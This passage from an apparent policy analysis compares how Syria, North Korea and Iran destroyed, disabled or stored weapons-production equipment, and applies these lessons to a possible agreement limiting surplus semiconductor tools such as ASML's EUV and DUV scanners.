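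The first inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October. Five days later, the OPCW and United Nations' *Syria chemical weapons destruction begins* (2013) reported that Syrian workers, supervised by the inspectors, had started using cutting torches and angle grinders to destroy or disable missile warheads, aerial bombs, and mixing and filling equipment. On 31 October, one day before the deadline, the OPCW-UN Joint Mission confirmed that critical equipment at all the declared plants was inoperable.

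By then inspectors had visited 21 of the 23 declared sites and 39 of the 41 facilities on them, Rappler reported. The other two sites, Safira and Tel Kurdi, were too dangerous to reach. Syria said it had abandoned them and moved their equipment elsewhere, and inspectors checked the equipment at its new locations. In November Syrian staff took sealed cameras with satellite positioning to one of these sites. Inspectors could authenticate the place and time of the images, which showed a long-abandoned building with heavy battle damage.

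The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2013) calls this first stage "functional destruction", meaning that the equipment had been made useless or inoperable. Syria still had to destroy the plants fully. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, notes that the Convention uses the word "destruction" without a qualifying adjective, and concludes that the new term must describe an intermediate step.

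### The hangars and tunnels

On 15 November, the Council set the deadlines for the second stage in the OPCW's *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013).

| Deadline | Facilities to be destroyed |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2013 | Mobile mixing and filling units, and mixing and filling plants with equipment still assembled, next to stores of weapon components or empty munitions |
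| 15 January 2014 | Plants with production lines that were intact, or disconnected but not yet dismantled |
| 15 February 2014 | Plants whose equipment had already been dismantled |
| 15 March 2014 | Plants that made other chemicals, and places with no equipment left |

The decision gives no reason for this order, but it roughly follows how quickly each place could have been used again. A filling machine next to a store of empty bombs would have been the most urgent problem. An agreement on chips could similarly deal with excess scanners still installed in working fabs before crated ones.

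Syria missed the deadlines for twelve facilities: seven aircraft hangars and five underground structures. Its detailed plan for them is dated 24 March 2014, nine days after the last deadline. According to the OPCW's *Destruction of Twelve Chemical Weapons Production Facilities in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2014), the Council was still encouraging everyone to agree on a plan in June. The Council also asked the OPCW's director-general to start arranging a contract with a commercial company without calling for tenders, and to ask the United Nations for equipment. It decided further on the twelve facilities on 24 July.

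Even then the work went slowly. The Express Tribune reported that experts were still deciding how to demolish the hangars with explosives, and that repeated delays had led to American protests. *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp, 2015), a review for the OPCW, counts 13 production, mixing and filling facilities destroyed by September 2014 and describes the work on the rest as nearing its final stage in December 2015. Syria had finished the work by the end of 2018 at the latest.

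The delay probably mattered less than its length suggests, because Syria would have had to obtain reactors and filling machines before it could use an empty hangar for production. Suitable buildings are also much easier to replace than the equipment inside them, although a hardened tunnel would have helped to hide new work.

### What the two stages offer

The first stage took 34 days from the Council's decision, whereas under the ordinary rules a state would have had to submit its plan 180 days before starting. Workers with hand tools could begin before anyone had agreed how to demolish a tunnel or who would pay for it. The declared equipment was already out of use when the second stage stalled.

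The second stage is needed because disabled equipment can be repaired. Iraq rebuilt casting chambers and a propellant mixer that inspectors thought they had dealt with, and North Korea restarted nuclear equipment that it had disabled. But a successful first stage makes the second less urgent, so governments have less reason to spend money and political effort on it.

Negotiators should therefore choose the first step on the assumption that the second will be late. If inspectors only disconnect a scanner's power and cooling, its owner could have it running again within weeks at any time during a five-year delay. If they remove its projection optics on the first day and store them in another country, the owner would first need to find new optics. Disconnection is closer to the Convention's normal closure, and removing the optics is closer to what happened in Syria. Removing the optics intact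 would also let the parties postpone the irreversible step, which may make the agreement easier to sign, but the stored optics would have to be guarded.

### Equipment that Syria did not declare

This applied only to what Syria had declared. In April 2014 the OPCW set up a team to check whether the declaration was complete. Syria amended its declaration 20 times over 27 rounds of talks with the team, adding parts of the programme it had left out. When Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, 19 of the 26 questions the OPCW had raised remained unresolved. These 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared, or that inspectors had been unable to verify.

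In January 2016 the OPCW confirmed the destruction of every chemical weapon that Syria had declared. A later OPCW investigation found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force used sarin twice at Lataminah in March 2017. The sarin may have come from hidden stocks or new production. In either case, Syria had kept sarin or the means to make it, despite thorough work at the declared sites.

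The 2013 decision let inspectors go anywhere in Syria, but a right to search the whole country has limited value if nobody knows where to look and a war makes many places unsafe. The Convention also lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of another, which only a three-quarters majority of the Council can block, though no member has ever requested one.

The new Syrian government has been much more cooperative. In July 2025 the OPCW (2025) said it had no doubt that the previous authorities had continuously tried to mislead it about the size of the programme. The OPCW's experts think as many as 100 sites may need inspection, Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March. At least two locations that inspectors visited in 2025 might qualify as sites Syria should have declared, according to a transcript of the UN Security Council meeting on 10 March 2026 (Rev, 2026). Further visits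 were on hold because of the conflict in the region.

Visits later resumed, and in August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the old government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on 26 November, according to Shatta's report for the state news agency, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026). These munitions show that the declaration was false, but they do not yet show whether Syria also kept a working production line.

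Part V requires members to declare any chemical weapons production equipment they have sent to or received from another state since 1946, including the other party, the date and the equipment's current location. This rule could help more with chipmaking tools than it did in Syria. In November 2013, Syria gave the OPCW information about equipment it had received between 1982 and 2010. In principle, inspectors can compare both states' declarations of each transfer, but suppliers of ordinary chemical equipment may not have known what it was for. Scanners would be easier to trace. If the Netherlands declared every EUV scanner that ASML had delivered, by serial number, a buyer could not easily leave one off its own list. The comparison would not reveal an etcher that a domestic company had built and never reported.

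## Reversible disablement in North Korea and Iran

North Korea in 2007 and Iran in 2015 agreed to put much of their nuclear equipment out of use without destroying most of it. North Korean workers removed parts from three plants and kept the parts, and Iranian workers dismantled thousands of uranium centrifuges and stored them under inspection. Both agreements later broke down, which gave each country the chance to reverse these steps. The two cases are probably the best available test of whether disablement or storage can substitute for destruction.

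### Twelve steps at Yongbyon

North Korea made the plutonium for its bombs at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang. A fuel plant made uranium rods, and a small reactor irradiated them, which turned some of the uranium into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then separated the plutonium from the spent rods. In October 2007, after talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, North Korea agreed to disable all three facilities in return for fuel oil, other aid and an easing of American sanctions. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) describes the first steps as temporary.

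Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist and former head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, inspected the disablement work in February 2008. His *Report of Visit to the Democratic People's Republic of North Korea (DPRK)* (Hecker, 2008) lists twelve disablement steps as the North Koreans defined them and estimates how long some would take to reverse.

| Plant | Step | Estimated time to reverse |
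|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Remove and store three tanks for dissolving uranium ore concentrate | About a year to restart the whole plant and make new uranium metal |
| Fuel | Remove and store seven conversion furnaces | Included in the same year |
| Fuel | Remove and store two casting furnaces and eight lathes | Close to a year, including work on uranium rods already in stock |
| Fuel | Bag nearly five tons of uranium powder and store it under monitoring | No separate estimate |
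| Reactor | Cut out sections of pipe from the secondary cooling loop | No separate estimate |
| Reactor | Remove the wooden interior of the cooling tower | A year according to the chief engineer, probably much less according to Hecker |
| Reactor | Unload 8,000 spent fuel rods | Close to a year to prepare a new load of fuel |
| Reactor | Remove and store the control rod drives | No separate estimate |
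| Reprocessing | Cut the cable and remove the drive of the trolley that brings in spent fuel | Months, for all four reprocessing steps |
| Reprocessing | Cut two of the four steam lines | As above |
| Reprocessing | Remove the motors that work the crane and doors for spent fuel | As above |
| Reprocessing | Remove the drives of the machines that cut open the fuel | As above |

Workers had finished ten of the steps by then. They had unloaded only 1,440 of the 8,000 fuel rods, and they could not remove the control rod drives until the rest were out.

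Hecker gives the working definition of disablement as making a restart "more difficult, but not impossible". North Korea stored all the equipment it removed, and inspectors used seals and cameras to detect any attempt to reinstall it. Under the same definition, an owner could disable a scanner by unbolting its projection optics and storing them in the next room.

The total repair time could have been shorter than the sum of the times in the table, because workers could have repaired all three plants at once. Hecker estimated that North Korea could restart everything in six to twelve months with about a quarter of the rods unloaded. His estimate rose to twelve to eighteen months if North Korea finished unloading the rods and gave up its stock of fresh fuel.

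North Korea refused to give up the fresh fuel. It had a full load of bare uranium rods, made before 1994 for a larger reactor that it never finished, and could probably machine and clad them for the small one. The United States included these rods in its list of disablement steps, but North Korea left them off its own. Bending the rods would have delayed a restart by several months, and selling them abroad would have delayed it by about a year. South Korea later discussed buying them, but North Korea wanted a high price and kept them.

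Hecker also expected the plants to become harder to restart the longer they stood idle, because the seals prevented maintenance. During an earlier freeze, from 1994 to 2003, one section of the fuel plant had decayed so badly that the North Koreans abandoned the building, and he considered two larger, unfinished reactors beyond saving. Russia, by contrast, returned stored tanks to combat after decades in the open. An agreement on chipmaking tools would have to state whether owners could service stored tools, since a ban on servicing might gradually disable them.

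### The cooling tower

On 27 June 2008 North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of foreign television crews. The demolition was the only dramatic act of destruction in the process, and it was not one of the twelve steps. It added little to the delay, because workers had already stripped out the interior, leaving an ordinary concrete shell.

Hecker had pointed out in March that North Korea would have to rebuild the tower's interior or find another way to get rid of the heat. When North Korea restarted the reactor in 2013, it used river water for cooling instead of rebuilding the tower. The water apparently came through a pumping system intended for a new reactor next door.

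The cooling tower was the one major item that North Korea could not put back, but North Korea turned out not to need it. Demolishing a fab's cooling plant would look just as dramatic on television and do about as little to keep the fab's scanners out of use.

### How long the restart took

After the UN Security Council condemned its rocket launch, North Korea announced on 14 April 2009 that it was leaving the talks and would restore the plants. It expelled the inspectors and on 25 April announced that reprocessing had begun. In November it said it had finished reprocessing all 8,000 rods by the end of August.

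Hecker had estimated that the disablement steps at the reprocessing plant would take months to reverse, but North Korea claimed to have reversed them in eleven days. The claim may have been premature, since no inspector remained to check it. But the workers also had some practice, because North Korea had stopped disabling the plants and begun to reverse the work in September 2008, during a dispute over sanctions and verification. It reached a new understanding with the United States that October. The parts were motors, cables and steam pipes, which an industrial workshop can refit quickly.

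The reactor took much longer to restart. North Korea announced the restart on 2 April 2013, and satellite images showed steam from the site in late August, more than four years after the inspectors had left. The longer of Hecker's estimates was eighteen months. The reactor may not have been harder to repair than Hecker thought, because the work apparently took about five months after the announcement. An estimate of breakout time gives the earliest date a state could resume production, but the state may have reasons to wait.

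One reason may have been that North Korea was building a plant to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. In February 2008 officials had told the American visitors that the country had no enrichment programme. Hecker writes in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* that in November 2010 he was shown a newly completed plant with 2,000 centrifuges, at the same fuel fabrication site where workers had removed the furnaces and lathes. The disablement steps had applied only to plutonium production. In a chip agreement, a party could similarly disable its EUV scanners while building up the DUV tools that make advanced chips by multiple exposure.

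Unloading the fuel rods made the reactor slower to restart, but left the rods in a pool on the same site as the reprocessing plant. Hecker estimated that they held 10 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for roughly two bombs. He had wanted the North Koreans to reprocess the rods once under inspection and then ship the plutonium abroad, but they reprocessed the rods without inspectors and kept the plutonium.

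North Korea also kept its trained staff. In 2008 it put off moving them to new jobs until the next stage, which never came. 38 North's *A How-To Guide for Disabling and Dismantling Yongbyon* (2019) treats this as a problem for any future agreement, which would have to keep the staff from moving to other parts of the weapons programme. Experienced engineers would matter at least as much in a fab, where they would have to requalify every tool.

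The *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026) noted in September that both the reactor and the reprocessing plant were still operating. Inspectors have not returned since 2009. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that North Korea finished the exterior of another extension to its Yongbyon enrichment plant in October.

### Iran's stored centrifuges

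Iran's 2015 deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China more closely resembles a limit on chip production, because it let Iran keep some equipment in use. Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope needed for reactors and bombs. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Iran agreed to cut its basic IR-1 centrifuges from nearly 20,000 to about 6,100. Almost 14,000 IR-1s became excess, as did about a thousand IR-2m centrifuges, which are several times as productive.

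Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, had more than 16,000 centrifuges before the deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed that by 16 January 2016 no more than 5,060 remained installed there, and no more than 1,044 at Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain. Iran had moved the excess centrifuges from Natanz to an underground hall in the same plant, where the IAEA monitored them continuously. Iran moved Fordow's excess there within a year, as IAEA (2017) confirmed.

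Iran removed IR-1 centrifuges quickly, at about 147 a day in the first four weeks, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants*. Reinstalling them would presumably take longer, because each cascade has to be airtight and its machines have to run smoothly together. Iran also had to remove and store the pipework and other infrastructure that served the excess machines, so it could not resume production just by cutting a seal, as it could have if the machines had stayed connected. Disconnecting a stored scanner's gas, cooling and vacuum lines would have a similar effect.

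Iran permanently disabled only one group of centrifuges, a cascade at its pilot plant. Workers removed the rotors, injected epoxy resin into the pipes and took out the electrical systems.

For a centrifuge programme, breakout time usually means the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The American government put it at two to three months before the deal and at least a year afterwards. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, put the post-deal figure at seven to thirteen months. For the lower estimate, the institute assumed that Iran would reinstall its stored IR-2m centrifuges, and it challenged those who claimed more than a year to explain why Iran wouldn't.

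If Iran had shredded the thousand or so IR-2m machines and stored everything else, the lower of the disputed estimates would probably have risen, perhaps by several months. Shredding a thousand of the IR-1s would have changed it much less. Parties that cannot agree to destroy all their excess chipmaking tools could likewise destroy the most productive ones and store the rest.

### What Iran put back

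The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept within the main limits for another year. In autumn 2019, at the pilot plant, it began reinstalling two cascades it had removed under the deal, one of 164 IR-2m centrifuges and one of 164 IR-4s. In late 2020 it started putting IR-2m machines back into the underground plant at Natanz, and by the end of 2021 it had about a thousand there, roughly as many as before the deal. It also added some IR-1s.

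Reinstalling the IR-2m machines took about a year, longer than the institute's lower estimate implied. But Iran was increasing the pressure in stages and was probably not working as fast as it could, and sabotage at Natanz in April 2021 also delayed the work.

Estimated breakout time then fell much lower than it had been before the deal. In early 2023 an American defence official put it at about twelve days. Stored machines explain only part of this drop, because Iran had also accumulated a large stock of highly enriched uranium and built many new centrifuges of better designs. It could build them because the deal left its centrifuge workshops in place, under monitoring that Iran later cut back. Destroying every excess machine in 2016 would have slowed the first year or two of the recovery but would not have stopped Iran from building the newer machines. Similarly, destroying a country's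 excess etchers would not stop it from building more if it makes its own.

Storage depends on detecting any reinstallation, and monitoring made this possible in Iran. While inspectors had access, Iran could not reinstall machines without the other parties finding out. Governments learned of the reinstallation mainly from the IAEA's reports, which gave them time to respond, but they failed to agree on a response that stopped it.

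In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all of them except one at Isfahan. Iran had told the IAEA about the Isfahan plant that year, but by November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors see the plant or return to any of the bombed sites. Bombing evidently ruined far more equipment than the deal had, but it left outsiders knowing much less about what Iran still had.

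### The core of the Arak reactor

Iran was also building a heavy-water reactor at Arak when it signed the deal. Western governments worried that the reactor could produce about eight kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for a bomb. Iran agreed to redesign it to produce about one kilogram.

The deal's nuclear annex, published by EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, required Iran to remove the reactor's core vessel, or calandria, and keep it in the country. A calandria is a large tank crossed by tubes that hold the fuel. Iran had to fill the calandria's openings with concrete so that the IAEA could verify that it "will not be usable for a future nuclear application". Iran did this in January 2016. UN inspectors in Iraq used a similar method when they had workers fill glove boxes with concrete.

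MEMRI's *Iran's Atomic Energy Organization Spokesman Kamalvandi Explains What Is Being Done* (2016), a translated television interview, records that the other parties first asked Iran to cut the core into several parts. Iran refused because it wanted to preserve the core whole "as a symbol of our nuclear industry". Using concrete instead let Iran keep the core whole, and inspectors could still easily confirm that nobody could put fuel into the vessel.

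Three years later Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, gave an interview on Iranian television that seemed to undermine the arrangement. MEMRI's *Iran's Nuclear Chief Salehi* (2019) translates his remarks of 22 January. He said that during the negotiations Iran had secretly bought similar tubes, as many as it would later fill, and that he had told only the country's top leader. If the negotiators had known, he added, they would have told Iran to put cement into the extra tubes too.

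Radio Farda's *Nuclear Chief Says Iran Hid Information About Heavy Water Reactor* first reported that Iran had cheated by not filling the reactor's core with concrete, then corrected this. Iran had agreed only to block the openings of the vessel it removed, and it had done so. Salehi was not claiming that Iran had faked the work.

He had spare tubes but did not claim to have a spare core vessel. Iran would still have had to fit the tubes into a new tank before it could revive the original design. He said Iran was building another vessel, but the redesigned reactor needed one and the deal allowed it. The deal's paragraph on the calandria covers the "existing" vessel and does not mention spare tubes, so buying them beforehand may not have broken that rule.

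Salehi also had a motive to exaggerate. Hardliners at home were accusing the government of ruining the reactor, and he was trying to show that it had given up very little. Newsday (2025) still described the purchase as his claim. Even so, the story is believable, because buying a set of tubes before signing would have been cheap and hard for inspectors to discover.

The tubes do not seem to have brought the reactor any closer to operation. In May 2019 Iran threatened to resume building it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces Countermoves on Nuclear Deal* (2019). The reactor was still under construction, with a planned start in 2026, when Israel bombed it in June 2025, more than nine years after Iran had removed the core (Cyprus Mail, 2025). The concrete probably explains only part of the delay, since the redesign depended partly on foreign help and Iran had meanwhile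 put its main effort into centrifuges. Israel was evidently not satisfied that the reactor was safe, and said it had targeted the component intended for plutonium production.

Filling the core with concrete has so far lasted better than storing the centrifuges. Iran needed about a year to reinstall them, but it had to manufacture a new core. Still, Salehi's claim shows how hidden spares can undermine disablement that ruins only one part. An agreement that relied on removing a scanner's optics would need a rule on spares like the Chemical Weapons Convention's. Inspectors would also have to compare the owner's list with the manufacturer's sales records, since whoever sold Iran its tubes knew about them even if the negotiators did not.

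### Reversibility as a bargaining tool

The parties chose these weaker measures largely because they could agree on them. North Korea accepted disablement as one stage and left dismantlement for later. Iran refused even to cut up an unused reactor core, so it probably would not have agreed to shred 14,000 centrifuges. According to Salehi, Iran's leaders expected the West to break its promises and wanted to be able to return quickly to where they had been. They would therefore probably not have signed an agreement that required destruction.

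Reversible steps also gave each country a way to respond when the other side was late. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008), Keith Luse, a Senate staff member who travelled with Hecker, reports that North Korean officials said they were matching the speed of disablement to the speed of the other five parties. They had received 200,000 of the million tons of fuel oil or equivalent aid promised, and the United States had not yet lifted the sanctions they wanted lifted. Luse checked with the State Department and concluded that the complaint about late deliveries was correct, although the suppliers had faced practical difficulties. The Americans were holding back because North Korea had missed its deadline for declaring its nuclear activities.

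North Korea responded by unloading 30 fuel rods a day instead of 80. The slowdown was a mild, visible protest that North Korea could end at any time. It let both sides argue about oil and sanctions without abandoning the agreement, and the American technicians stayed at Yongbyon. North Korea could not have protested this way if it had blown up all three plants in the first month.

North Korea later used the same leverage more aggressively. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (2009) describes how the country rejected American verification proposals and then threatened in September 2008 to restart reprocessing. In October the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, and disablement resumed. The threat had worked, but the two governments never settled how to verify North Korea's declaration, and the agreement collapsed six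 months later.

Iran responded to the American withdrawal in stages. In May 2019 it gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore its banking and oil trade before it took further steps. Each stage was small enough that Iran could offer to reverse it in return for relief. But Albright and Stricker (2019), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis*, judged that some of Iran's violations by that November were not fully reversible. Iran could put a centrifuge back into storage, for example, but its engineers would keep what they had learned from running it.

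In both agreements, only one side disabled equipment, in exchange for promises of oil, aid or relief from sanctions. In a chip agreement between the United States and China, both countries would have stored tools. Each could respond to a violation by reinstalling its own, which might deter violations. But if either government began to doubt the agreement, it would have a reason to reinstall its tools before the other did. This danger would be greatest if the tools could be running again within a few weeks. If reinstalling them took most of a year, both governments would have time to negotiate before either had any new chips.

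## What has happened to surplus chipmaking tools so far

Chipmakers have been disposing of surplus tools for decades without a treaty. They sell them, store them or return them to the manufacturer, and some of the tools end up as spare parts. These disposals show how long a surplus tool stays useful and where its parts go. No inspectors monitor them, so they can't show whether seals and cameras would work as well on scanners as they did on Iran's centrifuges. The best public figures cover ASML's scanners, and etchers and deposition tools may age differently.

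### How long a scanner lasts

*Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers, 2023), an article on ASML's website, reports that about 95 per cent of the lithography systems the company had sold in the previous thirty years were still active. More than 5,000 were working at the end of 2022, so only a few hundred had gone out of use.

A thirty-year total includes many machines that are only a few years old, so the PAS 5500, which ASML launched in 1991, is a better test of how long scanners last. According to ASML's *Three decades of PAS 5500*, more than 90 per cent of those ever built were still in use in 2021. That count includes machines that survive only as the "recycled heart of a new system", and ASML has a commercial interest in presenting its products as durable. But even a much lower share would mean most scanners can outlast the government that signs an agreement about them.

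ASML helps keep its older machines in use. According to its *Refurbished systems*, the company has bought back unwanted PAS 5500s since 1997 and has refurbished and resold well over 500. It guarantees that a refurbished machine meets its original specifications. ASML (2026) reports selling 27 used and 300 new systems in 2025, and 38 used and 380 new systems in 2024. These figures exclude machines that chipmakers sell directly to one another or through dealers.

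Circle Economy's *Extending the Lifespan of Semiconductor Equipment Through Module Upgrades and Remanufacturing* describes how ASML upgrades an older machine. The company keeps about 40 per cent of the original components and replaces the rest, half with new modules and half with remanufactured ones, some of them from discontinued machines. The rebuilt systems sell for 60 per cent less than the original price.

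A long working life matters to an agreement only if the machine can still make forbidden chips. Most refurbished PAS 5500s now make sensors and other simple devices, and no fab could use one to print the finest layers of an AI accelerator. But ASML now also refurbishes early models of the Twinscan NXT, its family of immersion scanners. These are DUV machines that print through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to get a finer image. Chinese fabs use one NXT model, the NXT:1980i, to make 7-nanometre AI chips.

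Some of the scanners used to make those chips were bought second-hand. In September 2025 TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a Financial Times report that Chinese chipmakers relied on ASML's DUV tools to make the country's most advanced processors, including Huawei's Ascend series. They had either acquired most of these tools before the export controls or bought them used from other countries. Surplus tools from other countries therefore became part of China's AI chip production, which is roughly what an agreement on excess tools would have to prevent.

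### The warehouses in South Korea

Two of the world's largest chipmakers have stored surplus tools, though not under inspection. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory-chip companies, had stopped selling used tools and were keeping them in warehouses. Reuters' *Samsung, SK hynix now store rather than sell used chipmaking equipment* summarises the reason as fear of breaching American export controls on China and Western sanctions on Russia. Three traders in used equipment told the Financial Times that this began in 2022, according to Mobile World Live, a telecoms news site. Another source said that some Chinese buyers were reselling tools to Russia.

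Samsung said only that it followed American export rules, and SK Hynix declined to comment, according to The Korea Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix stop selling used chipmaking equipment to China*.

Samsung and SK Hynix may have stored more equipment than the law required. American rules barred exports to China of equipment for more advanced memory and logic chips, such as logic chips of 14 nanometres or below. TrendForce mentions a rumour that the two companies also held back older, unrestricted tools because they wanted a standing American waiver that would let them ship equipment without a separate licence each time. If so, they gave up legal sales to stay on good terms with the government that controlled their supplies. The same pressure might help enforce an agreement, at least on companies that depend on foreign suppliers.

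Storage seems to have become a problem fairly soon. Gizchina, a gadget news site, wrote that SK Hynix had reportedly resumed selling some of its old equipment because it was running out of space. The site does not name its source, so this is weak evidence, but the problem is plausible because a memory maker continually replaces tools, and the old ones take up floor space and earn nothing. The companies also paid for warehouses when they could have scrapped the tools, which suggests that they expected to sell or use them later.

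Under an agreement, the owner of a full warehouse would keep asking for permission to sell. Governments could reduce this pressure by paying for the space, or by buying the tools and storing them themselves. They would also need to find out what the existing warehouses contain. No public count of the Korean tools appears to exist, and a deal between only the United States and China would not oblige anyone to make one.

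### Putting a stored scanner back to work

A used scanner must be dismantled, transported, reinstalled and requalified every time it moves to a new fab. The resale market proves that older scanners can survive this, but it doesn't show how fast the work could go in an emergency, because a commercial buyer usually has no reason to pay whatever it takes for speed. There seem to be no published figures for how long a scanner takes to return to specification after years in storage, so any time assigned to these steps in an estimate of breakout time is still a guess.

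EUV scanners are the hardest to move. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, notes that one weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in large cargo planes, and needs extensive installation, calibration and servicing. A customer cannot dismantle, transport and reinstall one without direct help from ASML, according to an internal ASML presentation described in Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*.

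ASML prepared that presentation to rebut a suggestion that one of its scanners had reached China, so it had a motive to stress the difficulty. A state with enough former ASML engineers might manage without the company. But if the claim is even roughly right, where EUV scanners are stored matters a great deal. A party that moved one from its fab to a distant warehouse and later left the agreement would still own an intact machine, but might not be able to reinstall it.

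Older scanners probably offer less protection of this kind. Chinese fabs have bought used DUV machines abroad, put them into production, and now also modify them without ASML's approval. A government should assume a capable owner could reinstall these tools on its own.

The deterioration of idle scanners is also poorly documented, though some problems are predictable. An immersion scanner's water circuits could corrode or foul if left full. EUV mirrors have to stay extremely clean. Seals and pumps age, and suppliers eventually stop making the control electronics for old machines. An owner who carefully drained and sealed a tool could probably prevent most of this damage, while one who only switched it off might face a long repair. The tools in the Korean warehouses would be useful evidence if their owners ever published what it took to restart them.

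Before settling on a storage rule, the parties could also store a few surplus tools of each type for a year or two under the proposed conditions, then time how long it takes to restore them to specification. Engineers from the manufacturer should do the restoration, because the owner would have a reason to work slowly to make storage look safer than it is.

### Used parts in Chinese scanners

Chinese fabs have also been buying parts of old scanners to improve the ones they already run. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, based on a Financial Times report, describes fabs, including some run by China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, using reverse engineering and grey-market components to process more wafers per hour and improve overlay, which is how precisely each layer lines up with the one below. The multiple-exposure method depends heavily on overlay.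 buzb.uz's *China is increasing AI chip production by upgrading older ASML machines*, another summary of the report, lists the parts as lenses, sensors and improved stages, which hold and move the wafer.

This creates a problem for any limit that counts scanners. Suppose a party may keep twenty scanners and must destroy forty. If the rules let it salvage stages and sensors from the forty, as the CFE Treaty let owners salvage engines and radios, it could use those parts to raise the output of the twenty it keeps. Its capacity would then fall by less than the two-thirds cut in its scanner count.

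Manufacturers can also build parts into whole machines. Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company, helped develop China's first advanced DUV scanner, which SMIC and Huawei are testing. The scanner reportedly uses projection lenses made by Zeiss, but the German firm told the Financial Times that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) cites industry sources who say such lenses could have come from China's secondary market.

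Nobody has shown where these lenses came from. If the sources are right, though, lenses that Zeiss made for ASML's scanners are now used in machines that ASML did not build and cannot trace. That is the strongest argument so far for counting each set of projection optics as a scanner.

The number of machines is still small. Yuliangsheng reportedly aims for twelve by the end of 2026. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, leads the production effort and has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng. She cites a plan for about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. The two reports may describe the same programme at different dates.

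These scanners are also well behind ASML's. According to Techzine's *Huawei leads China’s development of an ASML alternative*, the bank UBS puts Chinese lithography at about the level ASML reached in 2004, and SMIC still relies on Dutch machines for production. Huawei-linked funds have invested in a Chinese maker of precision optics and in a developer of light sources, the other main bottleneck. If those suppliers succeed, control over used lenses will matter less. For now, a salvaged lens seems to be worth far more to China than the rest of an old scanner.

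### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV scanner earlier that year. Former ASML engineers did much of the work, some under false names. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor. It could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip.

Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the team salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, sometimes using chains of intermediary companies to hide the final buyer. The prototype also contained export-restricted components from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates took apart components from EUV and DUV scanners and tried to put them back together, while a camera filmed each desk.

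The optics held the project back. The team struggled to obtain anything like Zeiss's mirrors, which take months to make, and relied on a system from a Chinese research institute that still needed much refinement. Parts from the second-hand market had apparently been enough to build a machine that could produce light, but not one that could make chips. This supports treating the projection optics as the critical module, and it also shows that a party stripped of its EUV scanners would not have to start from nothing if it could still buy the other parts.

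ASML disputes part of this account. After Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that American officials suspected an EUV scanner had reached China, the company said it had never shipped one there, nor any component specially designed for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). Its internal presentation lists 314 EUV scanners in operation worldwide and 26 retired, with none in China. In an interview the previous month, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that nobody can reverse-engineer a machine without having one, and that ASML tracks every EUV scanner it has shipped, except those dismantled and returned to it (AIChief, *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet*).

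Both accounts could be true. ASML's older DUV machines contain many useful parts, and some EUV components could have come from its suppliers without ASML shipping them. The American government has published no evidence of a complete EUV scanner in China. A manufacturer can evidently track 340 enormous machines, but it has much less control over the parts its suppliers make for them.

The prototype's current status is uncertain. In July 2026 Potkin said it was still years from production. In October Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was working on its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). In a separate project, Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, recently unveiled a prototype EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. A light source is only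 one part of a scanner.

The Chinese government wants working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV scanner within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, a specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China's announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States to drop its export controls. He says China claimed to have a DUV scanner years ago, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it for mass production.

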